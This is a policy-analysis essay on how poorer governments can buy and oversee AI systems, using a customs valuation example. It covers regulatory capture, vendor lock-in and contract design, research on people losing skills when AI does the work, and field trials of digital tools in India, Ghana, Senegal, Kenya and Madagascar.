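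Laffont and Tirole's other remedy is to reimburse the firm's recorded costs instead of paying a fixed price. If a ministry does this, a vendor with low costs gains little from keeping them secret, but it also has little reason to cut them.

The same reasoning applies to error rates, which matter more for oversight than costs do. A vendor that knows its system misses a third of undervalued shipments could lose the whole contract if the customs service found out.

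Companies seldom use cash to influence regulators. Laffont and Tirole list other means, such as future jobs for officials, personal friendships, not criticising the agency in public, and helping politicians who have influence over it. Evidence on jobs is thin, and *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) cites two studies that offer only weak support for the idea that officials go easy on future employers.

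### Capture by dependence on information

Agrell and Gautier focus on a kind of capture that needs no payment or promise. In their model, a regulator can spend money to investigate a firm and report to the government. The firm offers the regulator a free report that is less accurate, in a way that favours the firm. The government can see that it has received a report, but not who produced it or how good it is. So the regulator passes on the firm's report to save the cost of an investigation, and the firm keeps more of its information rent.

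A customs service could easily come to rely on its AI vendor's own accuracy figures without anyone taking a bribe. Valuing the 400 shipments in an audit sample by hand, at three hours each, would take one officer 30 weeks. Meanwhile, the vendor sends a well-presented quarterly report that gives an accuracy of 95 per cent, measured on cases the vendor chose, and the service forwards it to parliament.

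This happens in rich countries too. In 2001, when the Swedish government wanted rules on the quality of electricity service, the regulator endorsed a voluntary code written by the industry's association. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, but the regulator's proposal still drew on the structure and payment amounts in the industry's code. In the United States, the workplace safety agency relied on industry consultants who estimated that a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, would cost companies $1 billion. Companies spent between $228 million and $278 million.

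The two kinds of capture need different remedies. Bans on gifts and limits on officials' later jobs can reduce capture by money, but they don't help an honest agency that cannot afford to investigate. In Agrell and Gautier's model, the government has to pay the regulator more to get a better report, and may decide the improvement is not worth the expense. The regulator must also have the skill to investigate.

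The model has a worrying implication for agencies that never had the skill to produce their own reports. The firm sends its report only because the regulator would otherwise produce a better one, so a firm overseen by such an agency has no reason to send anything. In practice, vendors do provide reports because contracts require them or good figures help sales, but they have little incentive to be more accurate than the customer can check.

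Information from an interested party is still useful. Agrell and Gautier mention earlier work by Austen-Smith and Wright in which information from competing interest groups improved decisions on average, when the government could sometimes audit what they told it. In customs, importers could provide some of that competition by contesting valuations. But they will complain only when the system overestimates their prices, so their complaints would not reveal the shipments on which the customs service lost revenue.

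### Why poorer countries need different rules

Most regulatory theory assumes a capable regulator, honest courts and a government that keeps its promises. *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2009) surveys work that drops these assumptions, much of it by Jean-Jacques Laffont. The version in Wren-Lewis's thesis covers four weaknesses common in poorer countries.

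| Weakness | What goes wrong | What the theory favours |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | The regulator rarely learns the firm's true costs | Fixed prices, competition, one regulator for several sectors or countries |
| Limited accountability | Officials hide information in return for favours | Reimbursing more of the firm's costs, two regulators who report separately |
| Limited commitment | Either side reopens the contract, so companies invest less | Reimbursing more of the firm's costs, a regulator independent of ministers |
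| Limited public funds | Raising taxes to pay the firm is very costly | Reimbursing more of the firm's costs, higher prices, richer users subsidising poorer ones |

These recommendations conflict. A regulator that cannot check costs should pay a fixed price, but the other three weaknesses favour reimbursement, which requires it to check costs. A fixed price also disadvantages a weak agency because it gives the government no reason to collect data on the firm's costs. When something happens that the contract did not provide for, the government has to renegotiate without that data.

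Two regulators that report separately are harder to corrupt than one, because a bribe to one is useless if the other tells the truth. But a country short of experts would do better to put all its experts in one office. For AI, such a country might be able to have a neighbouring country's customs service do the second audit.

Overpaying a vendor does more harm where public funds are scarce. Laffont put the extra cost to society of raising a dollar in tax at about 30 cents in rich countries and well over a dollar in many poor ones. If lock-in lets a vendor overcharge one of those poor countries by $1 million, it costs the country's citizens more than $2 million.

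Mali shows what can happen when a government copies rules from elsewhere. In 2000 it privatised its water and electricity company on a model that had worked in rich countries, with an independent regulator and prices high enough to cover costs. Many people could not afford those prices, so the government subsidised the company. Politicians were soon constantly negotiating with it, which undermined the regulator. The parties attempted a major renegotiation in 2005, and the foreign operator left soon afterwards.

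### Contracts that make it possible to leave

The World Bank's advice on buying AI is mostly about keeping switching costs low. It starts from the rule that governments should buy only what they can govern. An agency with weak procurement staff that orders a custom-built model will not be able to run it. Studies the Bank cites found that one in six information technology projects went over budget by about 200 per cent. The rule is sensible but hard to apply in agencies without their own experts, where AI would be most useful.

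The Bank recommends contracts that give the government ownership of the system's data and its accumulated context, including interaction logs, operating manuals and settings in formats that another supplier can use. In the customs example, such a clause would cut the switching cost from $20 million to $12 million. This would lower the most the supplier can charge from $11 million to $9.4 million a year, saving the government up to $8 million over five years.

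The Bank also wants interfaces that work with other companies' products, no exclusivity, limits on price rises and a right to hold a new tender. It prefers small contracts, managed by a permanent team inside the government, to one large project that ends when the system is launched. Small contracts make it cheaper to replace any one supplier, but they give the team more suppliers to supervise, so a customs service with two procurement officers may prefer a single contract.

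Some governments want to avoid foreign suppliers by building their own models and data centres. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2026 report, warns that such "AI sovereignty" is expensive and does not always work. Singapore planned to train language models for Southeast Asia from scratch, then switched to adapting open models once better ones were available.

Using several suppliers is a cheaper way to avoid depending on one. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the cost of learning a new product, which a customer pays once, from transaction costs, which it pays every time it switches. A customs service that used one supplier at its main port and another at its land borders would already have paid to learn both systems, so it could move work between them more cheaply. However, it would have to pay for both systems in the meantime.

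### Whether a weak agency can enforce them

A contract clause is only useful if the agency can write it properly and make the supplier obey it. Wren-Lewis gives several reasons to doubt that agencies can do either. In one survey, 44 per cent of regulators in developing countries admitted that they lacked a good understanding of the different ways to regulate prices and profits. Companies usually have better lawyers, so the situations a contract fails to cover tend to favour the company. Companies may also break clear rules, as Ghana's fixed-line telephone monopoly did when it entered the mobile market although its terms explicitly prohibited this.

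The customs example shows how much enforcement matters. Suppose the service thinks the supplier might ignore the clause on logs. At a price of $10 million, leaving is worthwhile only if the expected switching cost is below $15 million, which requires at least a five in eight chance that the supplier will comply. If the service thinks compliance is less likely than that, it stays, and the clause does not affect its decision.

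The service can improve its odds by testing the clause early. It could require a full export of the logs every year and pay a rival vendor a small fee to confirm that it can load them. The service's staff would not need to understand the files, and the rival would have a strong incentive to report problems. A weak agency should probably rely mainly on clauses whose breach anyone can see, such as an export date or a price limit. A limit on errors is much harder to enforce because someone has to know the correct answers.

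Countries can also share the work. A few good lawyers could draft a model contract for many agencies, so each agency would not have to anticipate every problem itself. CGD points out that much of the existing guidance on buying AI is for rich countries, and that key parts are more than five years old. It plans to develop tools for poorer countries. It raises the idea of tying a contract to a standard test, so that a government can switch when another supplier scores better, but wonders whether such tests change too fast for contracts to rely on them.

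Joint purchasing would increase the bargaining power of small states. The World Bank points to Gavi, which combines many countries' demand for vaccines, and to X-Road, a data exchange system that Estonia, Finland and Iceland own together. The Bank suggests that governments could jointly commit to buying AI tools that meet common standards for auditing and moving data. A supplier is less likely to ignore ten small customs services than one. The comparison with vaccines is imperfect, because a vaccine works in much the same way everywhere, while a valuation system needs local price data. Choosing a single product instead of shared standards could also reduce competition. If ten neighbouring countries all bought from one company, its rivals might leave the region, and there could be no one else to bid in the next tender.

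For enforcement, Wren-Lewis discusses agreeing in advance on an expert panel to settle disputes and setting aside money for legal costs. Several countries could share the panel and the fund. The panel could easily decide whether a supplier had handed over the logs, but in a dispute about accuracy somebody would still have to show it what the pumps were worth.

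## Studies of skills lost or never learned when AI does the task

Experiments can partly show whether people keep, or ever gain, the knowledge to settle a dispute about accuracy once a machine does the work. The best evidence comes from studies that tested doctors, pilots, programmers and school pupils without the machine after they had used it for a period.

### Skills that experienced people lose

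The most cited study of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at four Polish centres that adopted an AI tool in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, and the tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. All 19 were experts, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It was 28.4 per cent across 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and 22.4 per cent across the 648 examinations they did unaided in the three months afterwards.

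There are reasons to doubt that doctors lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

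The AI-assisted examinations add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the tool arrived. Yet in pooled randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the doctors lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because the unaided doctors in them also used AI on other days and may have lost skill as a result. A simpler explanation is that the patients changed, in which case lost skill did not cause all of the fall in unaided detection.

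A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than how often they found an adenoma but needs no laboratory. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Their odds of finding one were 7 per cent lower afterwards than before, though the data are consistent with anything from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 30 per cent.

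Both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using AI on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may be temporary. If so, it would affect auditing an AI system more than replacing it. An officer who uses a valuation system most of the week and checks prices by hand one morning is in the position of the Polish doctors, while one whose service has cancelled the system's contract is in the position of the Norwegians and might recover.

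Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors who used AI did not get worse at detection without it. But people improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. There is much more evidence that clinicians worry about losing skills than that they lose them. Scientific American reported a survey of US health-care workers in which 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

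Airlines have faced this problem for longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft, and only two said they ever practised with all the aids off. Even so, their hand-flying skills were largely intact. On arrival and approach, flying by hand made no statistically significant difference to how well they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude.

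Their mental skills held up much less well. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude on their charts, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. All had learned this kind of navigation in their early training, and none still practised it.

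Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after switching off the fault-warning system without telling the pilots. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 looked at the other altimeters, which were working. All five who did not look strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who looked. Pilots whose airline training sometimes included puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

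The altimeter test is closer to an audit than anything the colonoscopy researchers measured. The pilots easily noticed that a number was odd but had trouble working out which number to believe. A customs officer who senses that $35 is too much for a pump has the same problem, but without a second reading to compare.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss, and some pilots may never have been good at navigating without the computer. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others makes loss a more likely explanation. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of position had decayed significantly. Hand skills may fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016), based on a manual landing approach by 126 randomly selected airline pilots,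 concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills.

The more often pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight, the more navigation errors they made, and the drifting accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences in errors between pilots. People who daydream may be worse navigators to begin with, though. Casner and colleagues think that pilots can keep their mental skills by following what the computer does and checking it as they go, but they doubt whether anyone can concentrate for long on a machine that seldom fails.

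### Skills that novices never learn

Those doctors and pilots had learned to do the job by hand before they came to depend on a machine, but recruits who start with the machine may not learn to do it themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned the engineers to write two features with Trio, either by hand or with an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, and the researchers encouraged them to work fast.

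The engineers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those who did not averaged 67 per cent. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme made the project possible, reports in its summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), that the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. Shen and Tamkin had weighted the quiz towards the skills they thought people need to oversee code written by AI. They suspect the engineers without AI learned to find errors because they made more of them and had to fix them alone.

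Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into groups by habit. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged below 40 per cent on the quiz. The other 12 asked it to explain things, sometimes as well as writing code, and their groups averaged 65 per cent or more, about the same as the engineers who worked by hand. Seven of these 12 asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they were faster than every other group except the one that handed over all the work. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, though, so those who asked more questions may simply have been more curious. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would know a year later.

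*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, in Turkish high-school mathematics. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version called GPT Tutor that had safeguards to protect learning, and a control group with textbooks and notes. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did better than the control group on the practice problems, but scored 17 per cent lower on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. The safeguards removed most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

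The chatbot users did not think they had learned less. An agency therefore cannot find out whether recruits are learning by asking them.

Four sessions are a short time, and the pupils did not choose the tool. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period. It matches a survey of 26,811 pupils in one county in central China, which asked when each had started using AI, with up to 30 months of homework and exam records. It then compares changes in the scores of pupils who started using AI with changes over the same months for pupils who never did. Six months after starting, AI users' homework scores were 18 per cent higher and an assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 per cent lower. Scores also fell on the entrance exams for high school and university, which cover several years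 of material. Those falls took about two years to reach their full size, 24 and 18 per cent respectively, so a shorter study would miss most of the effect.

About four-fifths of established users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, and they accounted for nearly all the loss. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. The loss seems to come from skipping the work, as Shen and Tamkin's results also suggest. Pupils with the highest scores before AI lost the most, about 24 per cent compared with 16 per cent for the weakest third.

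The size of these effects calls for caution. Average monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education research, though the fall is roughly half as large when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from an AI tutoring programme in Nigeria. He points out that another factor, such as parents leaving to work in another province, might both push a child towards AI and lower the child's marks. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who did not use AI ever had a fall that large within six months. AI also cut pupils' total weekly study time by only 5 or 6 per cent. For that to produce a 20 per cent fall, homework must teach far more than other study, or pupils must also have used AI for work that the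 homework records did not cover. Strömberg and colleagues think both are likely.

The penalty shrank over time. In early 2023, pupils who had been using AI for five months scored about 25 per cent lower than they otherwise would have. By June 2025 the figure was 16 per cent, and the penalty shrank by about as much in a fixed group who had started in October 2022. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting, but did not observe how. Schools are unusually well placed to adapt because they test everyone without AI every month.

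Even so, they were slow to notice the decline. By June 2024 the county's average had fallen only 3.4 per cent, since most pupils had not yet started using AI. A teacher who saw one subject would have thought the decline large but not extraordinary. Homework was misleading, because among AI users with above-average homework, those with better homework did worse in exams. A recruit's valuations could mislead a customs manager in the same way if they improve every month but the recruit makes them with the system open.

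### When the tool teaches

People can also learn more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates ordinary AI tools while they learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Those who had used AI then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and still had the advantage a week later. The students worked under supervision on a task meant for learning, so they plausibly had less reason than the Chinese pupils to use AI to finish early. Strömberg and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kestin and others in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than in a class.

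Workers can also learn from AI on the job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied call-centre workers whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers, and found that the workers kept some of their gains when outages stopped the suggestions. These workers see a good answer in full and find out within minutes whether it solved the customer's problem. A customs officer who receives the figure "$35" sees no reasoning to copy and may never learn whether the figure was right.

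The evidence on trainee doctors is more limited. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was withdrawn. Almost all of the apparent lasting gain disappears once the analysis allows for which doctors did the examinations, as three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors.

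Software can also teach where teachers are overstretched, a situation closer to that of a weak agency. Mindspark, a program used in Indian schools, adjusts its lessons to what each pupil already knows. The newsletter Forked Lightning describes an 18-month trial in which Mindspark raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. There was a lot of room for improvement because a typical class spanned five or six grade levels. But Strömberg and colleagues cite a series of trials in rural China in which learning software had strong effects only when staff followed the protocol and were closely monitored. Safeguards in a tool also require supervision, and a low-capacity agency has few supervisors.

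### What carries over to a customs service

The finding most likely to carry over to customs work is that people learn less when they let AI do work that would have taught them something. It appears in studies of Turkish pupils, quizzes given to programmers and Chinese exam records, and nothing about the job seems likely to protect customs officers from it. Officers with a queue of containers are under the same pressure as engineers told to work quickly. The finding also fits the knowledge-collapse model's assumption about effort.

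The evidence that experienced officers lose their skills is weaker. In the example of three inspectorates, inspectors lost their skills faster once they saw fewer cases. The Polish results support that assumption, but the Norwegian results do not. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens when the experienced people retire.

The participants in these studies also worked or studied where mistakes are easier to notice than in a weak agency. Doctors have senior colleagues and a laboratory that can establish whether a growth was an adenoma. Turkish and Chinese pupils have teachers who know the answers, and a programmer's code fails if it is wrong. A service with five valuers may have nobody who could notice if one valuer's skill slipped.

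The control groups had these advantages too, which limits what the experiments can show about an agency that never had any experts. Engineers without AI learned more because they had clear instructions and a task they could complete by struggling with it. For a recruit with no experienced officer to correct her, a tool that explained its prices might be the best teacher available. But governments buy valuation systems to clear containers, and a system is unlikely to teach recruits if its contract never mentions teaching.

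Most of these researchers tested whether people could do the task, and checking someone else's answer may be easier or harder than that. The main exceptions are the debugging questions and the faulty altimeter, and in both, people had trouble with the part that matters for an audit. Those tests involved 52 engineers and 16 pilots, so they are a reason to test officers directly but a weak basis for predicting how they would do.

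An agency can run that test itself by having officers price old shipments without the system, using shipments whose true prices it already knows. It needs many shipments to detect a loss of skill. If officers got 90 per cent of prices right this year and 84 per cent next year, the fall would be the same size in percentage points as in Poland. With 200 test shipments each year, chance alone could easily produce a difference of six or seven points, so the fall would not be clear evidence of lost skill. With 400, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points, so the fall would stand out. In a service with five valuers, each would have to price 80 shipments, which would take six weeks at three hours a shipment. A service with no shipments of known value would have to borrow some from a neighbour.

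## Field trials of digital tools in weak administrations

A test of individual officers cannot show how a whole agency will respond to a new tool, because an agency also has supervisors, contractors and sometimes officials who would lose money if the tool worked. Economists have studied digital tools inside several such agencies in poorer countries, mostly with randomised trials. Most of the tools were simpler than today's AI, such as a fingerprint reader or a map on a tablet, but an AI system would have to work with the same officials and poor records.

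### Taking payments out of local officials' hands

India guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, village officials called field assistants recorded who had worked, and the wages then passed through several government offices to a post office. A field assistant could report that a worker had earned 150 rupees when she had earned 100, pay her 90 and keep 60. Some field assistants claimed wages for people who had not worked or did not exist.

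The state hired banks to take over the payments. The banks brought in technology companies, which recruited village women to hand out the cash and check each recipient's fingerprint against a smartcard. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied eight districts with about 19 million people, comparing 112 subdistricts that a lottery had put first in line for the new system with 45 that it had put last.

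After two years, only about half of the payments in the subdistricts that got the cards first went to people with cards. But workers there received their wages six to ten days sooner and earned 24 per cent more from the scheme, while the government spent no more than in the other subdistricts. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the share of wage money that went missing fell from 31 to 18 per cent, although a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. They also estimate that the system, which cost $4 million, gave workers $38.5 million a year that officials would otherwise have taken.

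Official payments looked almost the same in both groups, so the government's own records could not have revealed the difference. It appeared only when surveyors asked roughly 8,000 households what they had actually received.

People in villages that had switched to the banks got their money sooner whether or not they had a card, so the change of organisation probably explains the speed. Less money went missing, but only for people with cards, which suggests that the fingerprint check reduced theft. Cards were not assigned by lottery, so the comparison between people with and without them is weaker than the main one. Field assistants who could no longer claim wages for people who had not worked seem to have offered more real work, and the share of households with work on the scheme rose from 42 to 49 per cent.

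Andhra Pradesh also replaced suppliers that failed. It had given each district to a single bank, and by late 2009 the banks in eight of 23 districts had made very little progress. In early 2010 the state gave those districts to banks that had already done the job elsewhere. Officials could do this without understanding fingerprint matching because they could see how far each bank had got and had other suppliers already doing the same work.

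In 2013 the government of Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped the cards after local officials, who were losing income, passed on far more complaints than praise. It kept them partly because of the trial's results and because at least nine in ten recipients preferred the cards. Without the trial, ministers would have heard mainly from those officials. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that the gains could still fade if the officials find ways around the system. They also describe Andhra Pradesh as relatively well run, so a weaker state might have done worse.

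### Guiding officials or choosing for them

In the average Ghanaian local government, only 27 per cent of properties have an official address, and collectors deliver 43 per cent of property-tax bills. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022, revised 2025) reports a trial with all 56 collectors in the municipality of Madina. Half of them, chosen at random, got a tablet with a map showing their location and that of a selected property. Every collector had six weeks to work through about 145 bills and received a commission of 8 per cent.

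Collectors with tablets delivered 27 per cent more bills and collected 103 per cent more tax than collectors without them. The tablets helped them find houses faster, and they used the time saved to visit owners more often and talk to them for longer. The tablets held no information about who was likely to pay, but by the end the collectors who used them knew more than the others about which households could pay.

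The tool took over a task that taught collectors little and left them more time for one that taught them a lot, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that officials will never acquire skills. But the collectors learned about particular households, and the municipality moves each of them to a new area after every campaign, so the next collector has to start again unless somebody writes the knowledge down.

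The tablets may also have increased bribery. Surveyors asked households indirectly whether collectors in their area demanded unofficial payments or pocketed taxes. Where collectors had no tablet, 13.9 per cent of households thought so, and the figure was 11.6 percentage points higher where they had one. The sums were small compared with the extra tax. IGC's *The promise and pitfall of technology* suggests that the tablets gave collectors more bargaining power, especially over poorer households. But Dzansi and colleagues found no change in how households rated the government's powers of enforcement. They raise the possibility that collectors who learn who will pay a tax also learn who will pay a bribe.

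The tablets did not make collectors easier to monitor, because the planned features for recording payments, issuing digital receipts and letting supervisors follow the work in real time were not ready for the trial. A private Ghanaian company built the system, and the trial was small, covering one municipality for six weeks. A 2019 pilot had similar effects, in which collectors delivered 32 per cent more bills and collected 79 per cent more tax.

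Senegal's tax administration tried using a formula to decide which firms to audit, a judgement officials normally make. Inspectors may know things about a firm that are not in any database, but leaving the choice to them also allows discrimination. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) described this trade-off in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* when they registered the trial. Inspectors chose half of the year's audits, and a transparent formula that scored each firm's risk selected the other half.

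The inspectors were much better than the formula at selecting audits. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits selected by the formula were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89 per cent less evasion than those the inspectors selected. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The World Bank's version of the study gives the reduction in detected evasion as 47 per cent, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The researchers think that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, because the task is complex, the data are poor and the inspectors are good at it.

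Some of the gap may be due to inspectors' reluctance. If they resented the formula, they could have dropped its cases or worked on them less carefully, which would have looked like a failure of the formula in the trial's results. A national rollout would face the same resistance.

The trial's most important feature for oversight is that Senegal still had inspectors who knew how to choose cases to audit. If the formula had picked every case, the administration would have had nothing to compare it with. The comparison counts only the evasion that auditors found, so the administration would need some random audits to learn what both methods missed.

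Research on property tax, also in Senegal, favours algorithms more. While the country was creating its first digital register of taxable property, researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to valuation methods that gave officials more or less discretion, then compared the results with market values from licensed assessors (Knebelmann and Sarr 2023, an early version). In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) conclude that officials' valuations fell short because they knew too little, not because they colluded with owners. Taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind whether an algorithm had made the decision.

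The two studies suggest that a formula is most useful where officials know least, which is a problem for oversight because those officials are also the least able to check it. In the property study, licensed assessors from outside the tax office did the checking, which is possible only in countries that have such assessors.

### Learning from an AI's warnings

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model from OpenAI to read the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. The tool shows green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can overrule it.

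*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of almost 40,000 visits between late January and mid-April 2025. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic, giving the tool to 57 and not to the other 49. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main part of the trial, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

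Clinicians who saw the tool's alerts also seemed to make fewer mistakes before they saw any advice in a visit. The first alert was red in 45 per cent of their visits at the start of the trial and 35 per cent by the end. For the other clinicians, the tool recorded alerts without showing them, and the figure stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned from earlier alerts.

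That is plausible, but clinicians could have avoided red alerts either by practising better medicine or by writing fuller notes, because the AI decides what is red and judges only what the clinician has typed. By the end, those with the tool wrote notes about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. The colours do reflect something real, since the physicians found diagnostic errors in 46 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis and in 21 per cent of those that ended with a green one, but the physicians were also working from the notes. These measurements come from weeks when the clinicians had the tool, so they do not show how well the clinicians would have done after losing it.

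The order of work may explain why the results look better than those from Polish endoscopy. The colonoscopy tool marked suspicious spots while the doctor was still searching. AI Consult responded after clinicians had written down their own decision, so they had to think before finding out whether the AI disagreed.

The gains depended heavily on management. In the first month clinicians left many red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors were only about 4 per cent lower than in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individuals and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent.

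Penda had the staff to check the AI tool's work, so it is a poor stand-in for a weak ministry. Its quality team could see the tool's responses to more than 8,000 requests a day. Before the trial, the team checked 100 random cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. Penda can also switch models, because the tool consists of instructions to a general-purpose model, not one trained specially for the job. Penda was an informed customer before it had the AI, and Korom and colleagues call it a particularly strong setting.

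OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes, so some caution is warranted. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How insiders defeat a tool

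The managers at Penda wanted the tool to work, but the local health administration in Rajasthan, in northern India, apparently did not. A non-governmental organisation kept time-stamped records of whether government nurses were present at their health posts, and the government punished the worst absentees. *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster's 2016 registry entry for a study they published in 2008, reports that the scheme worked extremely well at first. After a few months, the administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and 18 months after the start the scheme had no effect.

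The administration undermined an attendance scheme for nurses in Udaipur, India, by changing which absences counted, so nobody had to tamper with the records. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that insiders quickly undermine such schemes if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a trial of a similar idea with teachers in schools run by a non-governmental organisation, where time-stamped photographs and pay incentives raised attendance and test scores.

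Patients gained little even while the nurses were coming to work, because the number of patients hardly increased. On average, a health post had fewer than one patient at any given time. A dashboard of nurse attendance would have shown a great success in those months.

Madagascar collects 48 per cent of its tax revenue at the border, according to VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs*. The rules require customs to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, so that an importer's broker cannot choose a friendly one. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption in Customs*, tested the assignments at the main port and found that they were not random.

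Suppose a port randomly assigns a broker's 200 declarations among ten inspectors. Each inspector should get about 20, and chance will rarely give any one of them more than 30. If one gets 60, somebody is almost certainly steering the declarations. In Madagascar, the declarations that departed from random assignment carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to call them fraudulent and cleared them faster. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about 3 per cent of all taxes collected. A few inspectors and brokers were responsible for most of it.

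Customs then handed the assignment of inspectors to a third party, a small-scale version of contracting out inspection itself. This stopped the old manipulation, but insiders found a new method and corruption revived. In a separate randomised trial in Madagascar's customs, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that giving the service better information reduced fraud, though corruption appeared to weaken the effect.

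The detection method is useful to a weak agency because nobody has to know what a shipment is worth. A clerk with the assignment records and a spreadsheet could run it every month. But it detects only the kind of cheating it was designed to find. Someone also has to want the results, and in Madagascar outside researchers did the counting.

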